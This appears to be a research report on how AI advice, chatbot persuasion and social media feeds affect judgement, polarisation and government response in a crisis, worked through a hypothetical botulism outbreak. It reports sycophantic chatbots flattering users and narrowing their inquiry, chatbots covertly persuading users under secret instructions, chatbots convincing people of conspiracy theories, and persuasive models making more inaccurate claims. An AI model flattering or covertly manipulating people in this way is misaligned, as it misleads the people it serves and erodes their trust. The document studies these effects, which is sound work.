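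Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, added time pressure. When people worked without AI, a 30-second limit lowered their accuracy on a puzzle from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice scored 71.3 percent when it was set to give correct answers and 12.1 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. Time pressure had little effect on how likely people were to follow wrong advice. In a third experiment, some people still followed wrong advice even when they were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback.

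In a crisis, the best judgement is often that nobody knows yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

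In one of these experiments, access to AI cut the share of questions people declined to answer from 44 to 3 percent. In another, it raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. When participants with access stood to win or lose ten cents on each answer, they asked the AI less often and did better, but were still right only half as often as people without it. The effect was about as large when the advice appeared automatically.

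An official whose mistake could kill somebody would probably be more careful than a participant with ten cents at stake. But officials also face pressure from reporters and ministers to give an answer, which the people in the film quiz did not.

People may also keep believing a wrong answer after their conversation with an AI system ends. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) use the term "belief offloading" for cases where a person adopts a belief because of what an AI system told them, acts on it, and continues to hold it afterwards. For example, a chatbot might tell an official on Monday that somebody probably poisoned the sauce on purpose. The official calls in the police, and by Thursday treats deliberate poisoning as the agency's own assessment, though nobody remembers where the idea came from. The paper reports no experiment, so it can't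 show how often this happens, but other researchers have measured how conversations with AI change political views.

Offloading could also weaken skills that a team needs when AI is unavailable, for example after a cyberattack. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who had become used to AI help with endoscopy did worse without it. How people use AI seems to matter. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes research on programmers learning a new language, in which those who had AI write their code learned less than those who asked it to explain the concepts.

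### Automation bias

People show *automation bias* when they accept a machine's answer too readily. They may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Most experiments test only whether people follow wrong advice.

Experts can also be misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

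Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much smaller effect. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7 percent of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

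Training does not fully protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour course on using AI. All could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. Since no group worked without AI, the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

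*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a remedy. In it, 72 doctors with AI training judged cases with ChatGPT's help, again with planted errors. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of its advice from three other kinds of AI model. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

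People can also trust a machine too little, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

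Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar, so experience with chatbots might explain part of the gap. The cadets' training did not make them better at accepting correct advice. A crisis team may therefore need help judging when to accept AI's advice, as well as a warning that AI makes mistakes.

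### Sycophancy

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) showed this with a game in which 557 people guessed the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and a chatbot gave them another example before the next round.

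Of the people who used an ordinary chatbot with no instructions about examples, 5.9 percent found the rule. When the examples came from a list of random even numbers, 29.5 percent did. People's confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 with the ordinary chatbot but fell by 57 points with the random examples. People who used a chatbot instructed to flatter them did no worse than those who used the ordinary one, with 11.8 percent finding the rule, so the choice of examples may have mattered more than the praise.

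Batista and Griffiths explain the result with Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person should update a belief:

*new belief in a rule ∝ old belief × probability of the example if the rule is true*

Suppose someone thinks the numbers go up by two, and the chatbot chooses 8, 10, 12 as an example to match that guess. The example fits both this narrow rule and the true one, and because it was chosen to match the guess, it gives no new evidence about which rule is right. But a rational person who believes the example is random should become surer of the wrong rule. Far fewer sets of numbers fit the narrow rule, so a random example would be much more likely to be 8, 10, 12 if that rule were true.

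An investigator who asks a chatbot for evidence that the sauce caused the outbreak could be misled in the same way. The chatbot might accurately list nine patients, the symptoms and two earlier outbreaks from jarred food, but omit the two patients who don't fit. Asking what would be true if the sauce were *not* the cause should work better.

Sycophancy might also make disputes between colleagues harder to settle. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts in which sycophantic advice made people 28 percent and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic models were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Two agencies arguing over who should test the jars might each consult a chatbot and become more certain that they are right.

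### From the laboratory to the crisis room

In most of these experiments, people worked alone on problems with known answers, and few had much to lose. Members of a crisis team argue with each other, work within a chain of command and are accountable to the public, and they may not learn for weeks whether they were right.

Some evidence suggests that the experiments overstate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In those four, experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Several of the other nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics that looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments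 into their notes. A computer program could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from the notes of those who didn't.

The experiments may also understate the problem because they include many planted errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people miss a larger share of a machine's errors when the machine is consistently accurate. Suppose that one AI system is wrong in 20 percent of cases and its users catch half the errors, while a better one is wrong in 5 percent and its users catch a tenth. The better system still leaves fewer uncaught errors, in 4.5 percent of cases compared with 10 percent. But its users will have had very little practice at catching errors when a serious one occurs.

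### When many advisers share one error

A team's main protection against individual mistakes is that its members make different ones. If 50 advisers each estimate how many contaminated jars are in people's kitchens, some will guess too high and others too low, and the average will usually be closer to the true number than a typical guess. Averaging helps much less if all 50 have asked the same chatbot, because they are likely to share its errors.

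The loss can be expressed as an effective number of independent judgements:

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the number of advisers and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The formula gives the number of independent advisers whose average would be as accurate as the group's, assuming that all the advisers are equally accurate and each pair's errors are equally correlated. With 50 advisers, the effective number is about 14.5 if *r* is 0.05, but only about 3.2 if *r* is 0.3. Adding more advisers would barely help when *r* is 0.3, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, or about 3.3.

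AI could raise *r* because so many people use the same few models. Guingrich and colleagues point out that an update to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude could shift many users' beliefs in the same direction. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that some methods developers use to make models safe and helpful also reduce differences of opinion. Using models from several companies may help less than one would hope. On one set of tests, Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

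Sycophancy works in the other direction. A chatbot that agrees with every adviser would preserve the differences between them while making each one surer.

Nobody seems to have measured *r* in a crisis team, with or without AI, so 0.05 and 0.3 are only illustrations. People who trained at the same universities and read the same reports also share errors. A team whose members all defer to the minister may have a high *r* even without AI.

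Accuracy can make up for lost independence. If "typical error" means the standard deviation of an adviser's errors, the team's average estimate improves when

*(typical error with AI ÷ typical error without AI)² < (1 + (n − 1) × r without AI) ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r with AI)*

The table shows how much more accurate each adviser would have to become if AI raised *r* from 0.05 to 0.3.

| Advisers | Effective number at r = 0.05 | Effective number at r = 0.3 | Fall in each adviser's typical error needed to break even |
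|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 50 | 14.5 | 3.2 | 53% |

A small team has little independence to lose, so even a moderately better AI adviser is worth having. For a large group, the adviser has to be much better. If the members copy the AI, it has to beat the average of their own judgments, which is harder than beating a typical member.

In a crisis, a society often needs just one agency to spot the danger and warn the rest, so it matters whether agencies make the same errors, as well as how accurate they are on average. Suppose each of the nine countries selling the sauce has a food agency with a 90 percent chance of making the connection. If their errors were unrelated, the chance of all nine missing it would be one in a billion. Now suppose all nine adopt an AI system that makes the connection 95 percent of the time, and accept whatever it says. Each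 agency is now more accurate, but the chance that they all miss the connection is one in twenty. Real agencies already share some errors, so the real difference would be smaller.

As a precaution, advisers can write down their own estimates before they consult AI. The team can then treat the AI's answer as one more opinion. This takes a few minutes, which most crises allow.

### AI that helps a team use what it knows

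AI can also improve a team's judgement without recommending an answer. Córdova and colleagues asked groups to choose the best candidate and gave some of them an AI facilitator, which was not told who that was. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak, and argued for another option when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. With the facilitator, 56.5 percent of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6 percent without it. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

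When the AI wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only they knew, compared with 1.7. In a crisis team, such information might be a junior doctor's doubt about two patients.

This evidence is encouraging, but the group members were strangers in a text chat, and their task had one correct answer. They earned a bonus only if all three chose the best candidate, so they had a strong reason to agree. A human facilitator might have done as well or better, although few teams have one available in the middle of the night.

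### Signs of failure in the crisis room

Identical briefings are the easiest sign to look for. If three departments submit papers with the same structure, options and omissions, they may all have started with the same chatbot. Papers can also be similar because the facts are clear, so shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared conclusions. If there are eleven patients, two departments that both report eleven have probably both counted correctly, but two that both report thirteen probably have a common source. The same invented reference in both papers would be even stronger evidence, and citations fabricated by AI have already appeared in official documents.

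Another sign is *no recorded dissent*. A team may be unanimous because the answer is obvious, so minutes without an objection are weak evidence by themselves. Comparing them with what members wrote down before the meeting is more useful. If five of eight advisers privately doubted that the sauce was the source and nobody said so, something in the meeting kept them quiet, whether it was AI or the minister.

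Officials may also make *recommendations that nobody can explain*. Whoever presents a recommendation should be able to say, without notes, which evidence supports it and what would change their mind. A well-argued paper doesn't show that they can, because a chatbot can write a convincing justification for almost anything. For example, an official who recommends the recall should know that two patients don't remember eating the sauce, and have a reason for going ahead anyway.

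## Agreeing on a response: polarisation and persuasion

By Tuesday, the officials in the botulism case think the sauce is probably the cause and want a recall. But the factory is in a region that votes for the opposition. The regional newspaper calls the recall an attack on local jobs, an opposition politician accuses the food agency of inventing the danger, and some shoppers buy extra jars in protest. The minister doesn't have to persuade everyone, but the recall will work only if most shops clear their shelves and most households throw away jars that look fine.

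A dispute like this can block a response even when the evidence is clear. Some people judge the danger by how it affects their own side. Others would believe a doctor they know but not a minister they dislike. Politicians who privately favour the recall may oppose it because their supporters would call agreement a betrayal. The political scientists Sarah Anderson, Daniel Butler and Laurel Harbridge-Yong found that some American state legislators reject compromises that would give them part of what they want, largely because they expect their party's primary voters to punish them.

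### Do people reason to protect their group?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues argue that people tend to accept or reject evidence depending on whether it fits the beliefs of their group. They call this *identity-protective* reasoning. It can make sense for the individual, because one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but voicing the wrong opinion could lose that person friends. The theory fits less well when a wrong belief could kill the person who holds it, such as a belief about whether a jar of sauce is safe to eat. But after COVID-19 vaccines became available, supporters of the two main American parties died at different rates, which suggests that personal danger does not always override loyalty.

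In Kahan's best-known experiment, 1,111 Americans read a table of invented results. Of the patients who used a new skin cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. So 75 percent of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't. Many people instead notice the large number 223 and conclude that the cream works.

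People who were good with numbers were much more likely to interpret a table of data correctly. Other participants saw the same kind of table presented as evidence about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In that group, people who were good with numbers did well mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate were also the most divided.

Later research has not supported this last finding. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans.

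Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook have also pointed out that two people can disagree about the same evidence without either being biased. Suppose a government supporter thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the sauce is the cause. An opposition supporter, who remembers two mistaken recalls, puts it at 10 percent. A laboratory then reports a result that is three times as likely if the sauce is the cause as if it isn't. Bayes' rule implies that

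*new odds = old odds × 3*

The government supporter should move from 60 to 82 percent, and the opposition supporter from 10 to 25 percent. Both have reasoned correctly and moved in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown from 50 to 57 points.

The food agency needs to know which explanation is right. If loyalty makes people reject facts, the agency should look for a messenger from the other side, such as the opposition mayor of the factory's town. If people have simply had different information, good evidence should change their minds. Experiments with chatbots suggest that facts shift people's views, including those of many who start out opposed. But people talk to a chatbot in private, where changing one's mind is easier than in front of neighbours.

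### What social media feeds do to political division

Field experiments give little support to the fear that recommendation algorithms polarise people by creating filter bubbles. That fear is largely why these algorithms were the first kind of AI that people blamed for polarisation.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that most of what active American users saw came from like-minded friends, pages and groups. But only a small proportion of it was explicitly about politics or news, and few users saw like-minded sources almost exclusively. When the researchers reduced this content during the 2020 US election, users did not become measurably less polarised. The experiment that made Facebook and Instagram feeds chronological found no measurable effect on polarisation either. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization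 effects* describes three experiments in which slanted YouTube recommendations on gun policy and the minimum wage also had little effect on polarisation.

These experiments may have started too late to find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several current issues. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to hold a negative view of Ukraine's president than people who stayed on the chronological feed.

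Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss influence the algorithm has already had.

X's algorithm changed users' opinions without measurably changing how they felt about the two parties. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign to test whether a feed could change those feelings. *Science* published their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, in 2025.

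An AI model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight kinds of hostility, such as dislike of the other party or support for political violence. For a week, a browser extension moved flagged posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. Compared with a control group, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder.

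*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over a much longer period, six months around the same election. Most of the rankings used AI to favour constructive posts or posts that both parties would value. On average, the five rankings shrank the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. That gap had been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year for decades, so the change reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. The rankings did not improve news knowledge or empathy for the other side, or reduce support for political violence.

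These two experiments suggest that feeds have a small effect on dislike between parties. The true effect could be larger, because Stray and colleagues could not alter what people saw on their phones. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that people may write more angry posts if an algorithm rewards them. Neither experiment would detect this, because both changed only the participants' feeds.

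### How persuasive chatbots are

Unlike a feed, which selects what other people have written, a chatbot can answer a user's own objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. On average, the chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. In the one experiment with a follow-up, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

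Chatbots were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring its arguments to the user added about 0.4 points. But the claims became less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

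The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average chatbot in the experiments. The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, a food agency could require its chatbot to be accurate without making it less persuasive.

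In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and were paid to prepare. AI lost this advantage when it had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. Whether participants thought a speaker had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the speaker's claims that were false.

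When participants in these experiments returned 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for elections and long political disputes, but less so for a recall, because a household that believes a false claim for only a week may eat the recalled sauce during that week.

The evidence has weakened for a common fear, that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short debates against GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. The paper also reported that GPT-4 did better with these facts than without them, but an *Author Correction* (2026) stated that this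 difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these experiments put people into a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally.

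The secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single open conversation with a persuasive chatbot at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. For one question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the researchers estimated that the secret persuasion would change about 1 percent of votes and the open conversation about 21 percent.

The secret effort was weak partly because four in ten participants never saw a basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the chatbot raised the subject, it did so briefly. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it.

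A crisis would remove some of this protection. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but during an outbreak millions might ask whether a food is safe. Anyone who could change the chatbot's instructions would have far more opportunities to mislead people, and longer conversations in which to do it. However, journalists and officials would be asking the same questions and could compare the answers. Clumsy attempts are easy to spot, as in May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

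Distrust also limits how persuasive a chatbot can be, whether its advice is good or bad. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT's attempts to correct people's misconceptions about economics were less persuasive when those people had first read that it was biased against their party. Even without such a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them. An official chatbot that explained the recall accurately might therefore fail to persuade the people who distrust it.

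### Changing minds without driving groups apart

Persuasion can widen a political gap, narrow it or leave it alone. The effect depends on how far each group moves:

*new gap = old gap + movement of group A − movement of group B*

A is the group whose initial support is higher. Suppose 80 percent of government supporters and 40 percent of opposition supporters favour the recall. The table shows what three invented chatbots might do.

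| Chatbot | Government supporters in favour | Opposition supporters in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Argues for the recall and moves both groups equally | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Argues for the recall and moves doubters more | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Agrees with whatever each user already thinks | 85% | 30% | 55 points |

The British experiments most resemble the chatbot that moves doubters more. The most persuasive combination had an estimated effect of 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement, compared with 15.9 among everyone. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move. If a single chatbot argued for the recall with everybody, it would probably reduce disagreement. It would probably also do so if it argued for something false, so less disagreement is not always an improvement.

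Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about chatbots that agree with everyone, and sycophancy makes this worry plausible. People might also choose a chatbot that shares their politics, as they do with newspapers. But the large persuasion experiments assigned people a chatbot that argued for a set position, so they did not test what happens when people choose one that agrees with them.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican. At the start, the gap between how warmly participants felt towards the two parties averaged 47.5 points. The chatbot did most to reduce this gap when it posed as a member of the other party but agreed with the participant. Compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion,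 these participants had a gap 5.3 points smaller. Their opinions on the issue hardly changed.

When a chatbot from a participant's own party disagreed with them, the gap also shrank, but mostly because participants came to like their own party less. That may not help in a crisis, when officials need more trust rather than equal dislike of the parties. The effects on feelings had disappeared after a month.

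Part of the hostility comes from mistaken ideas about what opponents think. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* that Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. A chatbot posing as a typical Republican also understated this support, but by less than Democrats did. Talking for ten minutes with a chatbot posing as a supporter of the other party improved people's estimates of that party's views and raised their warmth towards that party by 4.3 degrees.

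In another of their experiments, people chose between a real conversation with a member of the other party and three minutes spent thinking about their own death. Of those who had talked with such a chatbot about immigration, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot. Most of the extra warmth faded within a week, though that might be long enough for a food agency's needs.

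The way a chatbot conducts the conversation also seems to matter. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), the chatbot either tried to win a debate or looked for common ground, and the researchers concluded that its approach affected how people's attitudes towards the other group changed.

### Correcting conspiracy theories

In 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which many researchers had considered almost immune to evidence. More than 2,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against their reasons. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

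Later trials have mostly confirmed this. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Several of the follow-ups come from members of the original team. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human. *Just the Facts* (2026) attributes the effect mainly to relevant evidence rather than rapport or storytelling. A separate Dutch and German team obtained similar results for conspiracy theories about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

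*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) is the most relevant test for a crisis because it covers theories that appeared immediately after two major events. Conversations of about seven minutes with a chatbot reduced people's belief in these theories and their suspicion of a cover-up, even though the chatbot had no large body of research to draw on. This may work because supporters of a new theory also have little evidence, so the chatbot can ask how anyone could already know it is true.

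But a chatbot can promote a conspiracy theory as well as refute one. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the chatbot argued for or against it. The researchers then arranged a second conversation for everyone the chatbot had deceived, to correct its false claims, but somebody spreading rumours about the sauce would not do this. The participants in these trials had also agreed to take part, whereas the strongest believers may refuse to talk to a debunking chatbot.

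### Finding a position that both sides can accept

A government may need agreement on a plan more than on every fact. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", described in Science in 2024, looks for such a plan. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and an AI model drafts several possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks one. The members criticise that draft, and the system writes a new version.

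More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together. This is encouraging, but the participants had agreed to look for common ground, and no leader was telling them to refuse it.

Polis, an online platform that Taiwan's government has used since 2015, works with much larger groups. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass, but cannot reply to one another. Software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements with support in every group. A simplified version of its score is

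*score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree*

Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200. The proposal "ban the sauce permanently" has the support of 90 percent of A and 20 percent of B. That is 76 percent overall, but the proposal scores only 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2). The proposal "stop sales until the tests are finished, and pay the workers meanwhile" has the support of 70 percent of A and 65 percent of B. It has less overall support, 69 percent, but scores 0.46 (0.7 × 0.65). The minister learns that paying the workers could win over much of the opposition.

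Taiwan's consultation on deepfake advertisements showed that an AI system can combine hundreds of citizens' proposals in a day. A government could use this method during a long crisis, though probably not in its first hours. But the participants may not represent the public, and a statement that everyone accepts may be too vague to act on, such as "food should be safe".

### Is AI risk becoming a partisan issue?

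AI may itself cause a future crisis, so it matters whether people's response to a warning about AI will depend on their party. In the United States, concern about AI differed little by party in 2025, when a Pew Research Center survey found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use. But 54 percent of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, probably in large part because a Republican was president.

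Politicians have also split within their parties. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI systems for dangers. President Trump then ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. In early 2026, the White House opposed a Republican legislator's bill in Utah that would have required AI companies to publish safety plans. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of AI data centres.

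Campaign money on AI also crosses party lines. Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports candidates of both parties who favour light national rules. Public First Action, a rival group led by a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one, supports candidates of both parties who favour stricter rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

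Republicans and Democrats were not far apart on climate change around 1990, but they divided over the following decades as their leaders took opposite sides. Views on AI could still split in the same way if one party sided with the AI industry and the other with its critics. Bills and political spending show which sides politicians and donors are taking, and repeated surveys would show whether voters are following them.

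### How to tell whether party loyalty is winning

If a society is judging a new hazard well, people's belief in the hazard should depend more on their exposure to it than on their party. In the botulism case, pollsters could ask people in towns with and without patients whether they think the sauce is dangerous. The table shows two invented results.

| Place and party | Belief when exposure matters more | Belief when party matters more |
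|---|---|---|
| Town with patients, government supporters | 85% | 85% |
| Town with patients, opposition supporters | 75% | 45% |
| Town without patients, government supporters | 50% | 80% |
| Town without patients, opposition supporters | 40% | 40% |

When exposure matters more, living in a town with patients raises belief by 35 points, while party makes a difference of 10. When party matters more, the figures are 5 and 40. Pollsters have to compare supporters of both parties within the same town, because otherwise a cluster of patients in an opposition region could look like an effect of party. They should also repeat the survey every few days, because a gap that appears only after party leaders have spoken suggests that people are following those leaders.

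For an AI hazard, pollsters could compare people whose bank or hospital had suffered an AI-assisted attack with people whose bank or hospital had not. Exposure is harder to define when a danger has not yet harmed anyone, so such a survey would be a poor guide to how people judge warnings about future AI systems.

Even a large gap between parties does not prove identity-protective reasoning, since the two groups may have heard different things from sources they had good reason to trust. Some people also give pollsters the answer that fits their party without believing it. In experiments on political facts, small payments for correct answers have considerably shrunk the gap between American parties. It would therefore help to ask people whether they still have a jar at home and whether they have eaten from it since the warning.

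## Deciding in government: gridlock, lost expertise and dependence on AI companies

By Wednesday, the opposition mayor of the factory's town now supports the recall. The minister has the power to order it but hesitates. An election is five weeks away, and the company may sue because the law is vague about recalls without a laboratory result. The agriculture ministry, which inspects the factory, wants to handle the matter itself. The food agency's only botulism specialist left in the spring for a job that paid twice as much.

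These obstacles, often called government dysfunction, each have their own cause, and governments faced all of them long before AI. AI makes some worse and has little effect on others.

### Why governments fail to decide

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for anyone who must agree before a policy can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argued that policy becomes harder to change when there are more veto players or when their goals are further apart.

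Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly a country regulates AI. A bill needs the support of a lower house that wants 3, an upper house that wants 5 and a president who wants 8. If the current law is at 6, it can't change, because the president will reject anything lower and the lower house will reject anything higher. The same is true of any current law between 3 and 8. Adding a fourth party with a veto would make no difference if it wanted 7, but would extend that range to 10 if it wanted 10.

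In the US Senate, any one senator can veto an attempt to advance a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut past the usual procedure. The Republican senator John Kennedy tried this in September 2026 with a bill for an AI "kill switch", according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, reports that a fellow Republican blocked it. If each of the other 99 senators had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, such requests would succeed only 37 percent of the time.

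The Senate can still pass laws. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill by the Democrat Mark Warner, but that two of his other bills passed, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. Such vetoes also stop bad laws. AI did not create them, and attempts to legislate on any new danger would face them too.

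The same is true of *short electoral horizons*. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded politicians for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A politician who prevents a disaster may get no credit because voters never see the disaster. In late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election, though the election was not necessarily the reason.

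*Split authority* is also an old problem. In the United States, different agencies regulate frozen cheese pizza and frozen pepperoni pizza. AI makes the problem worse because a single model can write malicious software, give advice on biology and deceive consumers, and the agencies responsible for these matters rarely work together. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), President Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" in October. The force might coordinate the agencies, or it might become another body for them to consult.

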